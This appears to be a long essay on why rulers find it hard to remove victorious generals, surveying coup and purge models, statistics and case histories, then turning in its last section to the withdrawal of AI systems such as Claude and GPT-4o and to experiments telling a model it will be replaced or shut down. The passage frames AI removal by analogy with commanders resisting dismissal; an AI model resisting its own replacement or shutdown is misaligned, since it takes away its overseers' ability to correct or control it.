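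The older explanation of military obedience is professionalism rather than calculation. Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), argued that professional officers are the safest kind. Civilians let them run military affairs, and in return they stay out of politics and come to regard obedience as part of their profession. Huntington called this objective control. He would have expected MacArthur to hand over his command at once, because professional officers obey lawful orders.

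In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), Feaver described the puzzle behind Huntington's theory as how to reconcile an army strong enough to do anything civilians ask with one obedient enough to do only what they authorise. In *Armed Servants* (2005), he offered a different solution, which borrows from the economics of employment. The public delegates power to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military, as *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* explains. At each step, those given power have interests of their own. Officers can "work" (do what civilians want) or "shirk", for example by dragging their feet. Their choice depends on how likely civilians are to detect shirking and then punish it. Civilians watch officers less closely when doing so becomes more burdensome.

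This approach is known as agency theory, and Feaver thought it fitted American history better than Huntington's account. The main objection to Huntington, quoted in Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, is that by many of his own indicators American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War. Agency theory also makes sense of MacArthur's behaviour before his dismissal. Truman easily caught him, since MacArthur kept publishing his views, but for eight months MacArthur received nothing worse than a reminder. His staff had concluded that nobody would dare do more. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines when civilians punish officers by comparing MacArthur with Colin Powell, who resisted Clinton over gay soldiers and kept his job.

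Huntington's professional ethic may still explain part of what officers do. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service back into agency theory. Feaver doubted that his agency theory would help much in countries where soldiers have no habit of submitting to civilians and coups are a real danger, but *Agency Theory*, a paper on African armies, argues that it is useful there too. However, the theory assumes that civilians can punish officers. A ruler who wants to dismiss a victorious general can't be sure of that, so a model of the dismissal has to let the general fight back.

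### Why an enemy can keep an army loyal

In the usual version of the guardianship dilemma, a dangerous enemy forces the ruler to build a strong army, and a strong army makes a coup more likely. McMahon and Slantchev pointed out that the enemy remains after a coup. Malian officers overthrew their president in March 2012, during a Tuareg rebellion, and then had to face the rebellion themselves.

In their model the ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then whoever is in charge faces the enemy. The general gets 1 if he ends up ruling and 0 if he ends up dead or in prison. If he stays loyal and the state survives, he gets a benefit *b* somewhere in between. A coup attempt costs him *c* whether or not it works. Let *q* be the chance that the coup succeeds and *p* the chance that his army beats the enemy. Loyalty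 is then worth *p* × *b* to him, and a coup is worth *q* × *p* − *c*. Rearranging these, he revolts only if

*q* > *b* + *c*/*p*.

The general is certain to bear the cost of a coup but may not survive to enjoy the prize. A stronger enemy lowers *p*, which raises *c*/*p*, so he needs better odds of success before he will attempt one.

McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30 in their graphs. They consider a weak enemy, about as strong as the ruler's guards, and a strong enemy, four times as strong as the guards. If the general's army is also four times as strong as the guards, the model's formula for who wins a fight gives his coup an 80 percent chance of success. Against the strong enemy he has only an even chance of surviving the war, so he would need an 85 percent chance of success to revolt, and he stays loyal. Against the weak enemy he needs about 63 percent, so he revolts.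 With no enemy he would need 55 percent.

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can prevent a coup by giving the army less than it could use. In the model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a strong enemy gives the general a large army, and if the general learns that the enemy is weak, he uses that army against the ruler. If the ruler expects a weak enemy, he keeps the army small and loyal, but may lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev therefore expect the risk of a coup to be greatest in a long peace, when threats are hypothetical and opinions about them can diverge. Two statistical studies they cite find fewer coups during wars and crises, but explain the pattern differently.

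The game ends once somebody has faced the enemy, so the formal results don't cover the peace that follows. McMahon and Slantchev discuss that peace in *Appendix C*, an online supplement to their article. A general who was loyal because of the enemy may stop being loyal once he has beaten it. The ruler could depose him or deprive the army of resources, but they concede that this "may often be difficult". They suggest that rulers who fear coups may prefer to keep several enemies, or to stop short of defeating one completely.

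### An army that stands aside

An army can be disloyal by staging a coup or, as Paine (2022) adds in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, by not defending the ruler against an uprising or a rebellion. Capable armies often survive a change of regime intact, perhaps because the next government needs soldiers too, so they have little reason to risk much for the current one. In Paine's model, a capable army fights for the ruler only when the rebels are so radical that they threaten everyone in the regime, including the generals.

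The proofs in Paine's *Supporting Information* show that the army's choice between a coup and standing aside depends on how it expects to fare under the rebels. It prefers a coup, which at least puts it in charge, if it would do badly under them, and prefers to stand aside if it would do well. In between, it prefers a coup if the rebels are weak and standing aside if they are strong. The ruler's chances get worse as the army's prospects after the regime falls improve. Beyond a certain point, he does better with a less capable army that is tied to him personally.

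Paine's result limits the scope of McMahon and Slantchev's more than it contradicts it. In their model, the general gets nothing if the enemy wins. That fits some wars, but a general who could keep his job under the enemy has less reason to stay loyal. Paine's model also implies that a ruler who dismisses a popular commander can lose power without a mutiny, if the army stays in barracks while a crowd storms the palace. Khrushchev fell in a similar way in 1964, when the army did not rescue him, although his opponents were colleagues in the party leadership, not the outsiders in Paine's model.

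### Competence or loyalty

Rulers might avoid the problem by never appointing anyone brilliant. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Their ruler depends on a deputy, the vizier, to deal with an enemy who may be weak or strong. A clever vizier can tell which, so he knows when he would gain by betraying the ruler. A duller one is less sure, and is therefore more loyal and cheaper to keep. But the ruler doesn't want a complete fool, who would waste resources on harmless enemies. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called this a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

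McMahon and Slantchev reject the trade-off between loyalty and competence. They object that the vizier's competence has nothing to do with his ability to defeat the enemy, which is surely what a ruler mostly wants from a general. In their own model, the ruler always hires the most able general he can find and controls him by limiting his resources, since troops are expensive but a more able general costs no extra.

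McMahon and Slantchev test the idea that rulers routinely discard competent generals after a war on the case of Saddam Hussein, who had promoted capable officers when Iran threatened to defeat him. If he had tolerated them only because of the danger, he should have removed them after the war ended in 1988. Excluding Saddam, the Iraqi high command of 1987 and 1988 had 27 members, and McMahon and Slantchev traced the later careers of 23. By 1990 or 1991, 11 of them held the same post, 8 had risen, 2 had retired, 1 had died in combat and 1 had died in an accident. Saddam therefore kept at least 19 of the 27, which counts against the idea. But he is only one ruler, and he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so he may have expected to need these officers again soon.

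In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, that may explain why rulers differ in their choice of deputy. In the model, a deputy may seize power and then needs a deputy of his own. A bumbling ruler goes without a deputy because he would have to share too much to prevent a coup. Idi Amin of Uganda, for example, had no regular deputy and often served as his own minister of defence. Most rulers who do have a deputy choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Very capable rulers can risk a very capable deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, on whom he relied for most of his time in power.

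All these rulers choose their subordinates with some idea of how able they are. But a general who seemed safely mediocre when appointed may prove excellent in war. The ruler then has a more dangerous subordinate than he intended, and everybody knows how good the general is.

### A worked example

The next example is the author's own and is simpler than any of the published models. A commander receives an order dismissing him. Obeying is worth 20 to him, seizing power successfully is worth 100, and a failed attempt is worth −50. If *P* is his overall chance of success, the expected value of resisting is 100*P* − 50(1 − *P*), or 150*P* − 50. Resisting is therefore worth at least as much to him as obeying when *P* is at least 70/150, or about 47 percent.

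Now suppose the war is still going on and the state has a 60 percent chance of surviving it, whoever is in charge. The commander has to beat the government and then the enemy, so the coup must succeed at least 78 percent of the time for his overall chance to reach 47 percent (0.6 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47). After victory, the coup again needs only a 47 percent chance of success. If he also expects the ruler to purge him later, so that obeying is worth −5, it needs only 30 percent.

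The table adds a commander who is sure of an honoured retirement, worth 40.

| What obeying is worth to him | Chance of success a coup needs while the enemy is dangerous | Chance it needs after victory |
|---|---|---|
| 40: he is sure of an honoured retirement | 100% | 60% |
| 20: the basic case | 78% | 47% |
| −5: he expects a purge | 50% | 30% |

The wartime figures assume that a loyal commander still gets his 20 if the enemy wins, perhaps by surrendering on decent terms. If he would lose 50 in a defeat whether he had been loyal or not, the enemy makes no difference to his choice, and he needs 47 percent in war as in peace. McMahon and Slantchev's general does lose everything in a defeat, and the enemy restrains him only because a coup involves losses for him even if he wins. So an outside threat makes a commander loyal only when it endangers something he would have kept by obeying, or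 when the coup itself involves such losses.

The example has several implications for timing, though none of them is evidence about real generals. A commander is least likely to resist dismissal while the enemy is still dangerous. That is also when the ruler most needs him, as Lincoln found in September 1862, but the example leaves out the ruler's needs. The riskiest time is just after victory and before the army goes home, because a smaller chance of success is then enough to make resistance worthwhile, and the commander still has his troops. A ruler who has not acted during the war would do better to wait until demobilisation has reduced the commander's chance of success. But the commander can foresee this, which gives him a reason to act before his troops leave. The anonymous writer at Newburgh made much the same argument to the officers.

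The example also suggests that a good exit strongly discourages revolt. Every 15 points added to the value of obeying raise the chance of success a commander needs before revolting after victory by ten percentage points. A commander who is sure of his retirement needs a 60 percent chance in peacetime, which is higher than the chance needed in the middle of the war by one who expects a purge.

Harsher punishment can also raise the bar for attempting a coup, up to a point. If the penalty for a failed coup were 100 instead of 50, the basic bar after victory would rise from 47 to 60 percent. But a ruler known for cruelty to failed rebels may also frighten generals who obey. If the commander starts to expect a purge as well, the bar falls back to about 48 percent, which removes almost all of the gain.

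### Promises that nobody can enforce

A ruler's guarantee of retirement is worth little to a commander, even if the ruler means it, because the ruler may gain by arresting him once he has given up his troops. The New Model Army faced this commitment problem in 1647.

Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, analyse the same difficulty for a whole military regime considering giving up power. They quote Geddes's observation that much of a dictatorship's bargaining power disappears "the minute they leave office". In 39 of 80 transitions to democracy since 1945, outgoing regimes tried to protect themselves by writing the next constitution. Fearon and Francois argue that a constitution alone does not protect them enough, because the new government can declare it illegitimate or gradually reduce the old rulers' share until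 it is only just large enough to make another coup not worth attempting.

Their solution is for the old rulers to keep direct control of something valuable, such as businesses or ministries, that the new government could take only by force. To change the deal, the new government would have to start the fight. Myanmar's generals reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military and required more than three quarters of the votes for any constitutional change. They also kept the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and their families and friends were well placed to profit from the foreign investment that followed. On those terms they let the party of their old enemy, Aung San Suu Kyi, form a government after it won the 2015 election, but they took power back in February 2021. In the model, such a deal may end in a stable democracy as the army's ability to stage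 a coup fades, but a clear sign that this ability is about to fade can provoke a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev are less worried about broken promises. They are replying to an earlier model in which a new democracy cannot commit to keep paying its soldiers. They point out that nobody can disband an army overnight, so the threat of a coup should make the government keep paying. That seems right for an army that stays together, but it doesn't help an individual general who has gone home, because someone else now commands the army he could have used to threaten the government.

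Keeping control of something valuable is also awkward for the removed general, because if he kept troops to enforce his pension, he would not really have been removed. He needs an asset that protects him without letting him take power. The marriages between Taizu's family and his generals' families are about the best example so far. Money abroad or a court that the ruler doesn't control might also work.

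### How officers choose sides

In a real crisis, the commander's chance of success depends largely on what other officers think it is, whereas the worked example takes it as given. For *Seizing power*, Singh (2014) studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in several of Ghana's. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the idea that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

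In a coup, officers dread being on the losing side, and most also dread firing on each other. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They backed whoever looked likely to win, partly to protect their own soldiers. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they seize radio stations. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Generals are better at it than captains because they have the connections to control what other officers hear.

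An officer's affection may have little effect on which side he backs, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a colonel loses 50 if he backs the losing side, gains 10 if he backs the government and it wins, and gains 30 if he backs a general he admires and the general wins. He should join the general only if he thinks the general has at least a 43 percent chance of winning. If the two gains were swapped, a colonel would need 57 percent. The two colonels would therefore choose differently only if they both put the general's chance between 43 and 57 percent.

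The same reasoning applies to a dismissal. Whether a general keeps his army may depend on whether his officers expect one another to obey the government, however popular or unpopular he is. The first officers to take a side matter most. Bradley's signature on MacArthur's dismissal showed every officer in the Far East that the Joint Chiefs supported it, and Ferdinand kept his order against Wallenstein secret until a few senior generals were ready to act on it. Sharif announced a new army chief in 1999 without such backing, and Pakistan's officers could soon see that their colleagues were ignoring the appointment.

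Singh's critics think he underrates belief and loyalty. Orbach points to the German plot of July 1944, when both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. He also cites the Japanese mutiny of February 1936, which was doomed once the emperor condemned it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that one of Singh's own cases, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

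These cases weaken Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters, but they fit the coordination game fairly well. Japanese officers who knew that their colleagues revered the emperor could guess what those colleagues would do once he had spoken. A constitution can have the same effect. If every officer expects the others to obey a lawful order, disobeying it is dangerous, even for an officer who thinks the order is stupid. Huntington's professional ethic may therefore work on officers who don't fully share it, as long as they think most of their colleagues do.

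### A self-interested commander who knows the odds

McMahon and Slantchev's first assumption is that "Every general is a would-be ruler," because their model doesn't cover generals who would never want power. But there have been such generals, or at least generals who wanted power less than they wanted to keep their word, and Washington at Newburgh was probably one. The worked example can include them. If the commander would lose 80 points for breaking his oath, whether or not the coup succeeded, even a coup that was certain to succeed would be worth only 20, the same as obeying. He would have no reason to revolt at any odds. But a ruler can't see how much a general values his oath, and one who plans to revolt will talk about his oath too.

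The models also assume that the commander alone decides what his army does. This assumption fits Ludendorff better than Fairfax, whose soldiers had organised without him.

Finally, the general in these models knows his own odds, even if the ruler doesn't know how strong the enemy is. Real commanders often have to guess how much support they have. They may underestimate it and accept removal when they could have won, or overestimate it, as Wallenstein did in 1634, and resist when they have no chance.

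## Cross-national statistics, natural experiments and surveys

The models give conflicting predictions about whether a dangerous enemy makes a coup less likely, and they cannot show how often rulers get away with dismissing a general. Some researchers have studied these questions using records of coups and purges since about 1950. Others have used surveys and the history of French regiments to study what people think of soldiers and war heroes. Hardly any of this work isolates the effect of victory.

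### Coups during and after wars

A long war against another country seems to protect a government from its own army. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, used event history modelling, which estimates how the chance of an event changes as time passes without it. They found that the risk of a coup declined during prolonged interstate conflict, and argue that such a war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. For example, an army at the front is usually far from the presidential palace. The main weakness of this evidence is that leaders partly choose their wars. A leader who fears his generals may avoid a war or settle it quickly, so long wars may happen mostly under governments that were already safe from coups.

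Civil wars show the opposite pattern. Bell and Sudduth (2015), in *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war*, compared years with and without an ongoing civil war in global data from 1950 to 2011. According to *Who Punishes the Leader?* (Sudduth 2020), coup attempts in those data were about 82 percent more likely during a civil war. The wartime attempts were less likely to succeed, and they were more common when the rebels were strong.

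This seems to count against McMahon and Slantchev's view that a strong enemy deters plotters. Bell and Sudduth think that war makes officers so miserable, and so unsure that the government will survive, that they accept worse odds of a coup succeeding. Both ideas can hold if officers expect to lose everything in a defeat, because loyalty is then worth little to them. War may also not be the cause, since weak, badly governed states have more coups and more civil wars, and statistical controls can remove only measured differences.

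Sudduth's 2020 article also examines who led the wartime coups of 1989 to 2015. When a war went badly under a leader who was responsible for starting it, the plotters tended to be the middle-ranking and junior officers who were doing the fighting. Leaders who were not responsible for the war were more likely to face coups by their own senior colleagues. Sierra Leone had both kinds of coup. In 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers overthrew the president, who had sent them to fight without proper training or pay, and in 1996 senior members of the resulting junta staged another coup. The junior officers were punishing failure, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an army treats a government under which it has just won.

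Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, calls for more research on why civil and interstate wars would differ. One likely reason is that an army fighting rebels is already inside the country and may be close to the capital. Officers may also be able to make a deal with rebels, whereas a foreign conqueror might abolish their army. A third reason comes from a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that Sudduth describes. In it, officers fear that the government will shrink the army once it has beaten the rebels, and the government may keep an oversized army to reassure them. The American Civil War doesn't fit neatly with other civil wars, because two organised governments fought it with large field armies. In that respect, McClellan's position was closer to that of a general in an interstate war.

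White (2020) argues in *The Perils of Peace* that agreements ending civil wars make coups more likely. He estimates that the risk doubles in the year after the signing, according to Civil War Paths' *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings*. The army may stand to lose from such an agreement. Nepal's 2006 agreement required the army to take in Maoist rebels. The army chief announced that he would refuse, and when that failed, the army recruited more non-Maoists to outnumber them.

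White's result resembles what happened in 1647 and at Newburgh, where soldiers became most dangerous when they were about to lose their positions or their pay. But governments usually sign peace agreements with rebels they have failed to defeat, so the armies he studied had mostly not won. They may have been angry about the terms of a compromise, which a victorious army would not have to accept.

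*Crises and Crisis Generations*, a University of Maryland dissertation, comes closest to isolating the effect of victory. It compares international crises by how they ended and finds that officers withdrew from government faster after defeats and stalemates, which implies that they stayed longer after successes. In China, the Korean War led to one wave of withdrawal straight afterwards and another in the 1980s, when men who had been junior officers in Korea had reached the top. The causation could run the other way, because an army that is busy governing may fight badly. The dissertation measures the army's place in government, which a country could reduce without dismissing its best general.

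### When rulers purge

Sudduth's study of purges covers 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She coded each year of each leader's rule, 3,200 in all, and found a purge of potentially threatening officers or security chiefs in 320 of those years.

Leaders who had taken power in a coup purged more than other leaders for about their first five years. At first, they were also unusually safe from being overthrown. Sudduth argues that a successful coup shows everyone how many armed men support the new ruler, so nobody wants to be the first to challenge him. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry dismissed three of the officers who had brought him to power within months of his 1969 coup. One of them later attempted a coup, which failed because other officers would not join. Emperor Taizu ruled a thousand years before the period the sample covers, but he fits the pattern well, since his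 guard commanders left soon after his coup.

Sudduth then estimated each leader's risk of losing power to a coup and compared it with the usual risk in that country. Leaders were more likely to purge, and to target the highest ranks, when the risk was below its usual level. This suggests that rulers do not purge mainly when they are most frightened.

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the risk of a coup, so Sudduth had to estimate it from such things as the military budget and how the leader took power. She also had to judge motives from news reports. She counted a dismissal as a purge if the officer was popular with other members of the elite, had criticised the leader's policies or was suspected of plotting, and she left out dismissals for incompetence. Some of these judgements must have been hard, because a ruler who wants to get rid of a popular general will often accuse him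 of incompetence.

Some rulers move against their commanders at the wrong time. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. President Vieira of Guinea-Bissau dismissed his chief of staff in 1998 and immediately faced a rebellion.

Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) found that after civil wars in autocracies, war was less likely to resume where rulers purged officers. They suggest that rebels see a ruler who can remove powerful men as too strong to attack. But if rulers purge when they are already secure, as Sudduth's other study indicates, that security may explain both the purges and the lower chance of renewed war.

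### Rival forces

Instead of removing a strong commander, a ruler can counterbalance the military with armed bodies outside its command. Erica De Bruin told Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* that she collected data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 documents and other sources. She compared governments that counterbalanced with those that did not, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail but no less frequent.

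De Bruin also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. She concluded that rival forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate (Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état*). Creating a new force, however, was associated with more coup attempts (The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*). One reason may be that the existing army sees the new force as a threat, as the New Model Army did when it had good reason to think that Parliament meant to use its rival force against it.

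Findings on counterbalancing depend heavily on how researchers measure the rival forces. Sudduth's review describes one study in which larger paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and successful coups, while the number of separate forces made no difference. In another, attempts were least common at moderate levels of counterbalancing, and success was unrelated to it. A reviewer at the Peace Research Institute Oslo agreed with De Bruin that counterbalancing does little to prevent attempts, but wanted to see whether her result on coup success would hold with a different measure.

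Counterbalancing may also get more soldiers killed. Pilster and Böhmelt, whom Sudduth cites, compared attackers and defenders in military engagements between 1965 and 1999. The more an attacker had done to protect itself from coups, relative to the defender, the more men it lost for each enemy killed. A government fighting for survival may therefore have to put off counterbalancing until the war is over, when the army that won it would see a new force as a threat.

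### Victorious rebels who kept their commanders

Some rulers never need to remove their winning generals. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine examine governments founded by victorious rebels, such as the MPLA in Angola and the RPF in Rwanda. They count 21 in Africa since independence and compare them with other authoritarian regimes. More than three-quarters of the rebel regimes formed after independence were still in power at the time of writing. Meng and Paine also say that rebel regimes were four times more likely to survive in any given year. Since most governments survive most years, this presumably means that their annual risk of collapse was about a quarter as high.

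They argue that a rebel leader in a long, hard war has to give his commanders real control or he will lose. By the time they take the capital, the leader and his commanders have relied on each other for years, so a promise to share power is easier to believe. The leader can then appoint one of them minister of defence instead of keeping the job himself. Most of the rulers in the case histories had no such relationship with their generals. Taizu did, and he still wanted his generals out of the guard.

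Twenty-one regimes is a small sample, and a long rebellion may produce a stable government for other reasons. In the *Online Appendix for Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine consider two of these, the strength of the ruling party and control of the countryside. Another limitation is that a regime can outlast its leader. In Algeria, Ben Bella's defence minister, Boumédiène, overthrew him, but men from the same liberation movement continued to rule.

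### Pétain and transferable credit

Cagé, Dagorret, Grosjean and Jha examined whether Philippe Pétain's reputation from Verdun later won him followers for collaborating with Nazi Germany, a policy that had nothing to do with Verdun. Comparing his admirers with everyone else would not settle this, because people may admire a general whose politics they already share, so the study relied on how the French army fought the battle.

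The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun. Pétain commanded there directly from 26 February to 1 May 1916, and other generals took over for the rest of the year. Whether a regiment served under him therefore depended on when its turn came, which had no obvious connection with the politics of the towns that had raised it. Of the 153 line regiments that fought there, 92 served under Pétain. *Heroes and Villains* compares the home municipalities of those 92 regiments with others in the same department whose men fought at Verdun under other generals. Because both groups sent men to the battle, a later difference between them might come from their men's service under Pétain.

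The two groups of municipalities had voted alike in 1914. The appendix to *Heroes and Villains* also compares them on non-political measures such as weather, elevation and the number of cotton-spinning firms around 1800. By 1919, the left's share of the vote was 11 percent lower in the Pétain municipalities, and an intelligence list of 95,314 people shows 7 to 9 percent more collaborators per head there during the Second World War.

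Two days before the second round of the 1936 election, Pétain gave a front-page interview intended to stop the left-wing Popular Front. In the week between the two rounds, the Pétain municipalities swung seven percentage points from left to right relative to the others. Bargaining between parties could account for some of this swing, since candidates often withdrew before the second round. But if the estimate is right, Pétain was still influencing voters twenty years after Verdun.

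Historians challenged both sides of the comparison, as Andrew Gelman's post on *Heroes and Villains* recounts. They looked at infantrymen who were called up in 1914 through the Châteauroux recruiting office and had died by the end of 1916. Only about 10 percent were in the town's own regiment when they died. The list of collaborators includes 9,403 of the at least 40,000 members of one fascist party. The list may partly reflect how hard its compilers searched in each area, if they searched some areas harder than others.

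Cagé and her colleagues replied that mixing up the regiments would make their estimate of the effect too low. Gelman accepts this as an average tendency but adds that other regional differences can more easily obscure a weaker signal. The gap in 1919 is another reason for caution, because Pétain's openly authoritarian politics came later. The election results at least do not depend on the faulty list, and they are the better evidence that his credit transferred.

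Even if the estimate is right, the effect on collaboration is modest. The list averages fewer than three names per municipality, so 7 percent more would give a regime some extra activists but would not win over whole towns. McClellan and MacArthur tried to turn military fame into votes and failed. Pétain came to power in 1940 without having to win an election, when the country was collapsing and politicians wanted someone people trusted. His example suggests that a commander's credit can go unused for decades and then become valuable in an emergency.

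### Does a new commander do better?

A leader considering replacing a general also needs to know whether the army will fight better or worse. In *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, a dissertation supervised by the political scientist Dan Reiter, Wagstaff (2017) studies American combat leaders in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam and how their superiors can make sure they are competent. Reiter and Wagstaff have also jointly studied whether changing commanders improves results.

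Armies usually replace commanders after bad results, and a division that has just had an unusually bad month will probably do better the next month under anyone, so improvement after a replacement doesn't show that the new commander caused it. The fair comparison is with divisions that did equally badly and kept their commanders. *‘The Marshall System’ in World War II, Myth and Reality* (Carlson 2020) describes some of these. George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, relieved some generals but left others in place after they had underperformed. But Marshall had reasons for treating them differently, and those reasons may also have affected how the divisions did afterwards.

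The same statistical effect works against anyone who replaces a winning commander. A general with an outstanding record has probably been lucky as well as good. Even an equally able successor should expect more ordinary luck, and the public will tend to blame any worse results on the leader who made the change.

### Public deference to the military

Many specialists in civil-military relations hold that civilians have a "right to be wrong", meaning that officers should give their advice and then carry out the elected government's decision, even if they think it foolish. *No Right to Be Wrong* (Krebs, Ralston and Rapport, 2021) reports a June 2019 survey in which Americans rejected this view and wanted civilians to defer to the armed forces to an extraordinary degree. The sample was 1,921 people, according to the paper's appendix.

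Party loyalty mattered as well. While Donald Trump was president, Republicans were less deferential to the military than Democrats, although one might expect the opposite. Democrats wanted the military to restrain him. Some apparent respect for generals is therefore dislike of the president, which may also have been true of some of the people who cheered MacArthur.

A June 2021 survey of 913 Americans, published in War on the Rocks, repeated questions from 1998 and 1999 and found greater deference to the military. The later survey recruited people through an online platform, however, so its respondents may have differed from the earlier ones. In Britain, Blagden, Krebs and Ralston found that many people wanted ministers to defer to the military even on whether to use force. The questions in both countries were about general principles, and someone who says that civilians should listen to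 generals might still accept the dismissal of a particular one.

An experiment could test whether a recent victory changes how people react to a general's dismissal. It would describe the dismissal to randomly chosen groups and tell only some of them that the general had just won a war. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The nearest recent work is from Japan. In a 2025 experiment by Shinomoto, average voters lost trust in the Self-Defense Forces when the forces disobeyed the prime minister. Kato, Oshida and colleagues (2026) revisit this result in *Personal Values or a Democratic Value?* and ask whether people react to the disobedience itself or judge it by their own values. The difference matters to a leader facing a popular general, because a public that objects to disobedience only when it likes the order would give the leader little protection.

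In July 2025, 58 percent of American voters disapproved of the Trump administration's removal of career security officials and military officers, according to National Security Action's *American Public Opinion on Trump's Handling of National Security* (2025). Hardly any of those dismissed were famous, yet the figure is not far below the 66 percent who disapproved of MacArthur's removal, so part of MacArthur's support may have been a general dislike of politicians firing officers. The comparison is rough because National Security Action is an advocacy group and its question combined civilians with soldiers.

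### Conflicts with the case histories

The statistics fit the histories best on timing. Stalin moved Zhukov when his own position was very strong, and Rajapaksa waited until he had won the war. Ferdinand II took a much bigger risk with Wallenstein in 1634, but he withheld his order until enough generals had changed sides. Rulers seem to look for a moment when the commander cannot retaliate, and try to create one if there isn't one already.

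A public dismissal can follow weeks of secret preparation, as Khrushchev's removal of Zhukov did. The many unpublished orders and private meetings in the case histories therefore do not necessarily contradict Sudduth, who says that purges usually happen in full view of the elite. Saddam Hussein, for example, announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle at a party meeting. Sudduth's data cover the purges themselves but not any preparation for them.

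The disagreement over how war affects the risk of a coup is harder to resolve. Lincoln could not spare McClellan while Lee threatened Washington, and none of his armies tried to overthrow him. Bell and Sudduth's results suggest that in many other civil wars an approaching enemy would have made a coup more likely. Lincoln's officers had grown up in a country where soldiers did not seize power, and the 1864 election gave them another way to remove a failing president. A government without those advantages cannot count on an enemy threat to keep its generals loyal.

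### The missing dataset

A full test would need a list of all successful commanders, whether or not they were removed, and nobody has compiled one. The largest dataset described in these studies, in *Purging Militaries*, contains 1,007 purges under 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. Its cases are purges, so it omits generals who won a war and stayed in their posts. It also leaves out democracies, although White (2017), in *Conflict, Generations, and Long-term Change in Civil-Military Relations*, noted that most of the successful coups of recent years had taken place in them.

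An invented example shows how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose 100 rulers each want to dismiss a victorious general, and dismissal would work 90 percent of the time against the 40 generals who are weak and 30 percent of the time against the 60 who are strong. If the rulers move only against the weak ones, 36 of 40 dismissals succeed, and a historian who studies them will conclude that removal works 90 percent of the time. If all 100 rulers had tried, 54 would have succeeded.

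Researchers could build at least part of the list. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) already studies which individuals a new dictator purges, and the same approach would work for generals. Researchers could take every interstate war since 1816 from the Correlates of War project, identify the main commanders on the winning side, and record where each was five years later. They would have to decide who deserved the credit for each victory, which contemporaries often disputed. It would be even harder to identify the generals who kept their posts because their rulers were too frightened to dismiss them, since those rulers had good reason to hide it.

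## What happened when people withdrew or replaced AI systems

On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the American government to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The war with Iran began the next day, and the armed forces used Claude to fight it. Removing Claude from their classified systems took more than six months. This is the closest case to taking an AI system away from an army at war, although Claude did not command anything. OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o chatbot model shows how far users' affection can protect a system. Researchers have also run experiments in which a model is given information that it is about to be replaced or shut down.

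### A quarrel over terms of use

Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the government's classified networks, through partnerships with Palantir and Amazon. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

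Anthropic's terms had always forbidden the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the two sides began discussing a new deployment in the autumn of 2025, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.

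The quarrel worsened when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that this made him wonder whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

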